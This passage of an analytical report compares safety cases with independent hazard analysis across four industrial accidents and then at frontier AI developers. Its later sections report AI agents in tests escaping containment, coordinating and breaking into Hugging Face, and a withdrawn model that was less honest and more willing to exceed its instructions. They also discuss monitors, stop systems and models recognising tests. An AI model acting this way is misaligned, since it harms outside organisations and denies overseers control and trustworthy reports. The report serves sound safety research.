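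*DesCert* (2022) argues that the safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition apart outside the engine's combustion chamber, and that engineers should avoid design features for which they can't make a short, convincing argument. A case that fully covered poor regulation, bad maintenance and every other source of failure would be too complex for anyone to check. This is a fair warning to an operator who adds another 50 claims after each cross-check. But a short argument can still omit a hazard, so the operator still needs the independent hazard list. It makes most sense to use that list first to look for hazards that a design change could remove, such as a hot duct beside a fuel pipe.

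#### An adviser and two missing indicators

The ministry did have an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but according to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. QinetiQ also didn't produce a hazard list that anyone could compare with the safety case, so its separate ownership gave little protection.

The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* finds that managers didn't follow trends in fuel leaks or analyse past failures of the hot-air ducts. Leak trends and duct failures would both have been natural indicators for H73, since the fire needed a fuel source and a hot surface. Counting the leaks in each bay per 1,000 flying hours, for example, would have tested the claim that an explosion there was improbable.

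Other warnings were available without a new indicator, and a better hazard list wouldn't have helped much if nobody had the time or authority to use it. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". In 1998, an airworthiness review had described low manning levels, declining experience and increasing demands on an old fleet. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In the years after the review, the Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported the aircraft, tried to cut its output costs by 20%, and the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped full airworthiness audits.

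### Texas City and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up. Flammable liquid escaped through the relief system and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All the dead were in or near trailers, some of which were only 121 feet (37 metres) from a drum that vented directly to the atmosphere.

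American refineries worked under a federal rule on process safety management, which covers fires, explosions and toxic releases but doesn't require a British-style safety case. So the accident isn't evidence of an omission from a safety argument, but it shows how a company can measure something carefully and learn very little about its most serious hazards.

The board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP judged its safety record by injuries to individuals, which come from things like slips, falls and vehicle accidents, as Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* describes. The usual American measure is:

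**injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked**

The figure of 200,000 is roughly the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. A hypothetical refinery whose 2,000 workers work 4 million hours a year and have 40 recordable injuries has a rate of 2.0. If salting icy paths halves the injuries, the rate falls to 1.0, whether or not the level gauges on the refinery's towers work. An explosion that injures 180 people adds 9.0 to the rate, but only in the year it happens.

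ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), however, quotes the board's finding that 23 people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion, or about one every 16 months. The refinery also recorded 399 losses of containment, such as leaks and spills, in 2002 and 607 in 2004. These events had much more to do with explosions than slips and falls did. Better reporting may explain part of the 52% rise, but it was at least a reason to investigate.

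Overfilling was also a known danger. The CSB report has a section on earlier incidents in which the tower had overfilled, and others on faulty instruments and the placement of trailers. A bow-tie diagram with "the tower overfills" as its top event would have shown the level gauge, the alarm and the relief system on one page. It would have included the trailers only if the analyst had thought about who was nearby, just as the surveying firm needed a floor plan to see that its crew slept beside the charger.

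The regulator didn't supply an independent view either. It did only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, and its national programme concentrated on sites with high injury rates. A refinery that reduced its slips and falls could therefore reassure its managers and attract fewer inspections.

Leveson mentions that an investigation of earlier incidents at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland had already warned BP that companies may feel falsely safe if they manage personal injury rates instead of process safety. After the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, the board again found that BP and the rig's operator, Transocean, had concentrated on worker injuries. EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored* reports that one of the board's investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City. Companies evidently find injury rates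 hard to give up, perhaps because injuries are easy to count and the rates usually improve when companies try to improve them.

### Überlingen and two conflicting instructions

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying towards each other at the same altitude over southern Germany. Controllers at the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide in Zurich were responsible for both. The controller on duty noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance device TCAS II signalled the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

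TCAS II avoids collisions by sending two aircraft in opposite directions, which works only if both crews follow its instructions or at least don't do the opposite. The assumption that they would was as much about people and their training as about the device, and in 2002 there was good reason to doubt it. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, BFU, concluded in its 2004 report that the international rules and the manuals based on them were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction in one passage and described air traffic control as the most important safeguard in another.

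The assumption about staffing had also failed. Two controllers were on duty that night, but one was resting, so the other covered two workstations. BFU found that Skyguide's management had tolerated this practice for years. Technicians were also working on the system, which left the controller without the visual collision warning on his radar screen or his normal telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried to ring Zurich, but couldn't get through.

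Each of these facts was easy to check. Skyguide could have recorded how many minutes each night a single controller covered two workstations, and set a lower limit for nights with maintenance. Airlines could have asked crews in training which instruction they would follow. It is less clear whether anyone had left these items out of a safety argument, because the BFU's findings cover rules, staffing and quality assurance, not the contents of a safety case.

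An STPA diagram would have shown a controller and a TCAS unit both giving vertical commands to the same crew, with no automatic signal telling the controller which commands TCAS had issued. STPA is good at exposing this kind of problem, but the industry didn't need it to find this one. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction against a TCAS instruction, and about 100 people were injured. The International Civil Aviation Organization didn't make clear that TCAS instructions take priority until November 2003, more than a year after the Überlingen collision.

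### Cruise and the second manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. According to their findings, published in January 2024, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact, because a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash, but it was very dangerous for the taxi to do so with a person under it. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised something had happened and stopped to investigate.

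Analysts using STPA could have included the command "pull over after a collision" and asked when giving it would be dangerous. One answer is "while somebody is under the vehicle", and they would then have to ask how the software could detect that. Cruise never published its full safety case, so outsiders can't say whether the scenario was missing from it. Cruise's engineers may have listed the scenario and relied on the software to classify collisions correctly, in which case the problem was a failed control rather than a missing scenario.

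Collision statistics couldn't have revealed the problem in time. When Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, it estimated that a similar accident with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had by then driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. At the higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one such accident in that distance is:

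**1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39%**

At the lower rate it is about 5%. Cruise could therefore have had an excellent collision record and still not known how its cars would behave with a person underneath. A better indicator would have been the share of low-speed contacts, in tests and on the road, that the software classified correctly. Engineers can stage hundreds of such contacts with dummies.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the following morning, but the company kept its driverless cars on the road until California suspended its permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, among other causes.

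### Identifying, monitoring and acting

The four accidents involved different combinations of three failures: failing to identify a hazard, failing to monitor it, and failing to act on what people knew.

| | Had people identified it? | Were they monitoring it? | Did they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | The duct fire, yes. The refuelling overflow, unclear | No leak trends and no analysis of duct failures | They rated the hazard tolerable |
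| Texas City | Yes, the tower had overfilled before | They counted leaks but paid more attention to injuries | Not effectively, despite years of warnings |
| Überlingen | Yes, both the staffing practice and the conflicting instructions | Skyguide didn't ensure continuous staffing | New rules came after the collision |
| Cruise | Unclear | Collision counts were too insensitive | The fleet kept driving for three weeks |

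These accidents give mixed support for comparing a safety argument with an outside list, because somebody had usually noticed the main danger. The comparison might have helped most with the refuelling overflow and the taxi's second manoeuvre, but the evidence that something was omitted is weakest in those two cases.

But the outside methods can do more than compare lists. A barrier register could have exposed the missing fire suppression on the Nimrod and the broken instruments at Texas City. Leveson attaches a planned action to each indicator, which might have helped with the Nimrod's ruptured duct if somebody had agreed beforehand that one rupture was enough to ground the fleet for inspection. But a plan still needs somebody with the authority to ground aircraft or stop a refinery, and none of these methods can give anyone that authority.

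### What hindsight does to the evidence

Anyone reading about H73 today knows which line of the hazard log to look at, but the people who worked with the log saw many hazards, a large share of them unfinished. An analyst who now draws an STPA diagram of the Überlingen collision also has the advantage of hindsight. Leveson accepts that the signs before an accident may be recognisable only in hindsight and may have seemed like noise at the time.

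Investigators also don't count the warnings that came to nothing. Imagine 1,000 aircraft fleets, ten of which will have a catastrophic fire. An airworthiness review gives a serious warning about nine of those ten, but also about 300 of the other 990. Somebody who investigates only the fires finds a warning in 90% of cases and wonders how managers could have ignored it. The managers face different odds:

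**with a warning: 9 ÷ 309 ≈ 2.9%**

**without a warning: 1 ÷ 691 ≈ 0.14%**

The warning is valuable because it points to fleets with about 20 times the risk, yet 97% of the fleets with warnings never have a fire. Grounding all 309 for a year would be hard to justify, but sending an engineer to inspect each of them would cost far less. The 1998 Nimrod review warranted at least an inspection, even if nobody could have known that a fire would follow.

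Successful checks also leave little public record. If an engineer on another aircraft noticed a hot duct beside a fuel pipe and had it moved, the change was probably noted in a maintenance record and didn't lead to an inquiry. We therefore can't tell from accidents how often an outside comparison finds something useful. We also can't tell how common these failures are from four accidents chosen to illustrate them.

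Claims about what would have prevented an accident need similar care. Haddon-Cave is confident that a safety case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have saved XV230. This is close to true by definition, since a proper case would have dealt with the hazard. It is harder to say what a competent but overstretched team would have achieved. Suppose the team had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of three steps: rating the fire hazard correctly, getting money for a repair, and finishing the work before September 2006. Its chance of preventing the accident would have been 0.8³, or about 51%.

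Researchers could reduce the effect of hindsight by collecting the documents of perhaps 20 similar systems, a few of which later had serious accidents. They would remove everything written after a fixed date and ask analysts to compare each safety argument with a new hazard analysis, without telling them which systems had accidents. The accident-free systems are essential for showing how many equally alarming differences the analysts find where nothing went wrong. The Nimrod would be a poor choice because any experienced safety engineer would recognise it.

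## Cross-checks and incidents at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have published little that compares a safety argument with an outside hazard list. The closest example is Mylius's 2025 STPA of a scenario from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues. In the scenario, an AI company lets a language model do research on the company's confidential code without knowing whether it can trust the model. Other models and human auditors check the model's work. Korbak and colleagues argue that these checks would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it.

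Mylius worked with six losses and 18 hazards, and analysed one of each: the loss of intellectual property, and the model sending confidential data outside the company. He followed up only four unsafe control actions, with one loss scenario for each. They are 27% of the 15 that he prints as examples, but he doesn't give the total. His numbering of control actions reaches at least 24. If each had about as many unsafe versions as the four in his table, there would be about 90, and he would have followed up roughly 4%:

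**24 × 15 ÷ 4 = 90**

He chose the four to show a range of technical, human and organisational causes, not because they were the most dangerous. For example, the safety team might delay a shutdown because the company wants to finish a research project, or because the team lacks the authority to overrule research managers. A safety command might also fail unnoticed because nothing checks whether it worked.

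Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that "may be missed by unstructured hazard analysis methodologies". He is right to say "may", because Korbak and colleagues didn't intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so it was bound to have gaps. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He knew the sketch when he did the analysis, unlike the analysts in the blind test at the nuclear plant. No company was operating the system he analysed, so there were no incidents to show which causes mattered. He also had no existing set of indicators to compare with his results, so the study can't show whether a developer's monitoring would have missed these causes.

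He recommends a trial on a real system, in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare the results with the risks the company already knows about and record the cost. Google did something similar for the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months and found defects in the system. Google estimates that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests a trial is affordable, though it's easier to recognise which defects matter after the incidents have happened. As of December 2026, no frontier developer seems to have published a comparable trial of STPA, bow-ties or barrier management.

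### When the test is the hazard

Mylius left pre-deployment testing out of his demonstration, which kept it small, but in July 2026 the danger came from testing. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The models were working as agents, able to use tools and carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They got out of their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes the occasion as "routine testing".

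eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during evaluations.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. It later found, in the same kind of test, that using the software and instructions from its public product could reduce the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. In this respect, the test was more dangerous than the product. A developer could find such differences by listing the safeguards in its product and checking which are missing from each test. Some will be missing for a good reason, but somebody should then write down what replaces them.

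The usual definition of a safety case makes it easy to overlook testing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) refer to a system that is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context". A developer that follows this definition literally can write a complete case for its product without mentioning how it tests the model.

The developers' own safety documents also dealt mainly with deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the lower level, High, must have adequate safeguards "before they are deployed". Only models at the higher level, Critical, must also have them during development. The full *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The break-in at Hugging Face caused far less harm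 than that. OpenAI says it also addresses many less severe risks, but this framework doesn't cover them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer. Its risk process applies to models released outside the company. It sometimes also applies to models deployed internally, but only for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The July incident fits that description quite well, except that a test may not count as a deployment.

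*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent research organisation METR, found that three developers' policies included conditions for halting development, so they gave some attention to training. But the policies treated evaluations as a way to measure risk, and called for them to "elicit the full capabilities of the model". This was reasonable, since a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe, but a thorough test is also more hazardous if the model is more capable than its containment allows for.

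Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, could in principle have covered testing. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the policy's commitment to an "affirmative case" that "identifies the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals". The quoted commitment doesn't prescribe a method for identifying those risks, so the risks identified would depend on what the case's writers thought of.

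### A known hazard and three early warnings

OpenAI's incident report lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the risks that the controls on its research environment were meant to address. OpenAI had set those controls according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". It hadn't expected agents in separate tests to coordinate, so in the shuttle operator's terms, it had listed the hazard but missed a cause.

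People also noticed signs of trouble before the break-in, which began on 11 July. About six weeks earlier, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to a test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only on 20 July, after Hugging Face disclosed it.

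OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A better hazard list might have prepared staff for agents that coordinate, but the alert of 27 June worked without one. OpenAI seems to have lacked an agreed action to take, such as stopping every related test as soon as agents communicate with each other.

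The outside review can't settle whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. All three warnings came before 7 July. The organisations' 91 pages are mostly about how the agents collaborated, and the account of the warnings comes largely from OpenAI.

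OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less dramatic case that gives clearer evidence of an omission from a set of tests. OpenAI gave some employees access to a model trained for long tasks, and their use revealed "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". The company paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Because it found the omissions by using the model, the case doesn't show whether a hazard analysis would have found them first.

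### The September proposal

By August, OpenAI had written in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally "also grow" as the models become more capable. On 28 September it went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

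According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the internal or external deployment of a model.

The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work. The documentation covers training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Once the training team has written its case, someone from another team writes a "dissent report", looking for holes in the argument and separately assessing the risk. The training team has to respond. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new finding, such as a vulnerability, could invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

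This improves considerably on a policy that requires safeguards only before deployment. With the plan to pause, new findings have a consequence, unlike the warnings of May and June. But as described in the published accounts, the proposal doesn't require a separate hazard analysis or indicators derived from one.

The dissent report comes closest to an independent hazard analysis. A new person looks for defeaters, and they should be less inclined to defend the argument than its authors. However, the dissenter starts by reading the argument, works for the same company and probably uses the same documents. They might find that a claim about containment is weak and still not notice that the case leaves out a hazard. OpenAI could improve this with little extra work by having the dissenter write and date their own list of hazards before opening the case.

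The proposed monitoring has a similar limit. It is meant to reliably catch known types of misaligned behaviour, which is a sensible minimum but leaves unlisted types without an indicator. OpenAI also wants to attack its own containment repeatedly to find weaknesses. This can reveal causes missing from the safety case, but it is less likely to reveal a hazard unrelated to containment.

OpenAI's later publications don't seem to fill the gap. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, states that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a further proposal, requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. Neither account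 mentions an independent hazard analysis. OpenAI may do one internally, but outsiders can't compare it with the safety cases.

### The beginnings of a barrier register

OpenAI has published several requirements that would fit in a barrier register. The first two rows of the table come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the third from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* and the fourth from OpenAI's November post. The last column is this report's suggestion.

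| Barrier element | Published requirement | What the register should also record |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring system | Alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces | Share of staged incidents that it detects |
| Responders | Pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Results of unannounced drills, including at night |
| "Control Room" stop system | Stops further model output within 35 seconds of the command | Date and result of the last test |
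| Training environment | No live internet access | Owner, and who may approve an exception |

Under the CCPS guidance, the first three rows form a single barrier. If each step takes as long as the requirements allow, the model stops about 61 minutes after the concern surfaces:

**30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes**

OpenAI has tested part of this barrier. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July incident with its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, so an hour's delay would have been acceptable in that case. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring after studying that incident, so the replay shows little about how the system would handle a different one.

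A second escape, on 20 September, gives better evidence. A model in training gained limited access to the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The response to this real event was much faster than in June, but the incident again involved a model reaching the internet, which OpenAI was by then watching for.

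### What is harder than on an oil platform

The boundary of an AI system is partly a matter of choice, unlike the physical edge of an offshore platform. Mylius drew his around the AI company and reasonably left out the internet, which a developer can't control, but the losses still have to include harm to people beyond the boundary. All six of his losses fall on the AI company itself, though he notes that a full analysis might consider other stakeholders. Damage to a company like Hugging Face would appear only indirectly, as a fine or a loss of reputation for the AI company. The operator can correct this at the first step of an STPA by asking outsiders which losses they care about.

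AI models also change much faster than valves. Norwegian companies have more than 20 years of test results for the same kinds of equipment, whereas OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra within a couple of months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the newer model did worse on alignment tests. It was less honest about its actions and more willing to exceed its instructions, so OpenAI cancelled the release. A correct safety case for the older model could therefore have been misleading about the newer one.

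Software has the advantage that tests are quick to run. A Norwegian platform may test its riser valves only a dozen times a year, but a developer could stage 3,000 incidents for a monitoring system in a few days. If the system detected all of them, and the incidents were independent and representative, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000. Making the incidents representative is difficult, because those staged with this month's model may be easier to detect than those next month's model would cause.

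There is also less agreement about what counts as a barrier. OpenAI counts alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend, among its layers of protection. Under the Norwegian definition, alignment would belong mainly to the safe and robust solution, since it keeps the dangerous situation from arising, while the isolated environment and the monitoring would be barriers. Alignment is also hard to audit. In its September proposal, OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, because a model that does may, unlike a valve, behave differently in real use. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least agree on definitions.

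The hardest problem is that some hazards depend on abilities nobody has measured yet. A developer needs to know roughly what a model can do to design a safe test, but it runs the test to find that out. Engineers face the same difficulty when they pressurise a tank until it bursts, so they stand behind a wall that could withstand much more force than they expect. A developer can similarly assume that a model is more capable than its predecessor and contain it accordingly, but it has to guess how much more capable.

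Better measures of capability would help with that guess, but the current ones are crude. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits on other evaluations and on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ in how well they can escape a test environment.

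### Who can stop the test?

Defenders of STPA can reply that much of the analysis doesn't depend on the model's abilities. Somebody is responsible for starting a test, somebody else receives the alerts, and somebody has the authority to stop the test. An analyst can diagram these people and the information they receive without knowing what the model will do. Because STPA assumes the worst case, the analyst can assume the model might escape and ask whether anyone would stop it in time.

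Mylius's study offers some support for this. One of his four unsafe control actions was a safety team delaying a shutdown, and he published it ten months before the on-call staff at OpenAI decided to let the test continue. This wasn't much of a prediction, since almost any system with a stop command could receive the command too late. But he reached it without measuring any model, and it points to indicators that a developer could have used in June:

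- the time between an alert about an agent's behaviour and a decision by somebody with authority to stop the test
- the share of such alerts that reach the leaders responsible for incident response
- the number of tests that restart before anybody has explained an earlier alert

The second might have been the most useful. OpenAI reports that the significance of the agents' messages wasn't apparent to those leaders in early July, although other employees had seen the messages in May. Part of the problem was feedback within the company, which a control diagram shows well.

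The reply has limits, because a developer can learn from the responsibilities who should stop a test, but not how strong the isolation has to be. An analyst who believed the tests were separate would also have drawn no connection between their agents, but could still have asked who was able to stop all the tests at once. The Control Room now provides a way to stop them all, because OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research project having its own off switch.
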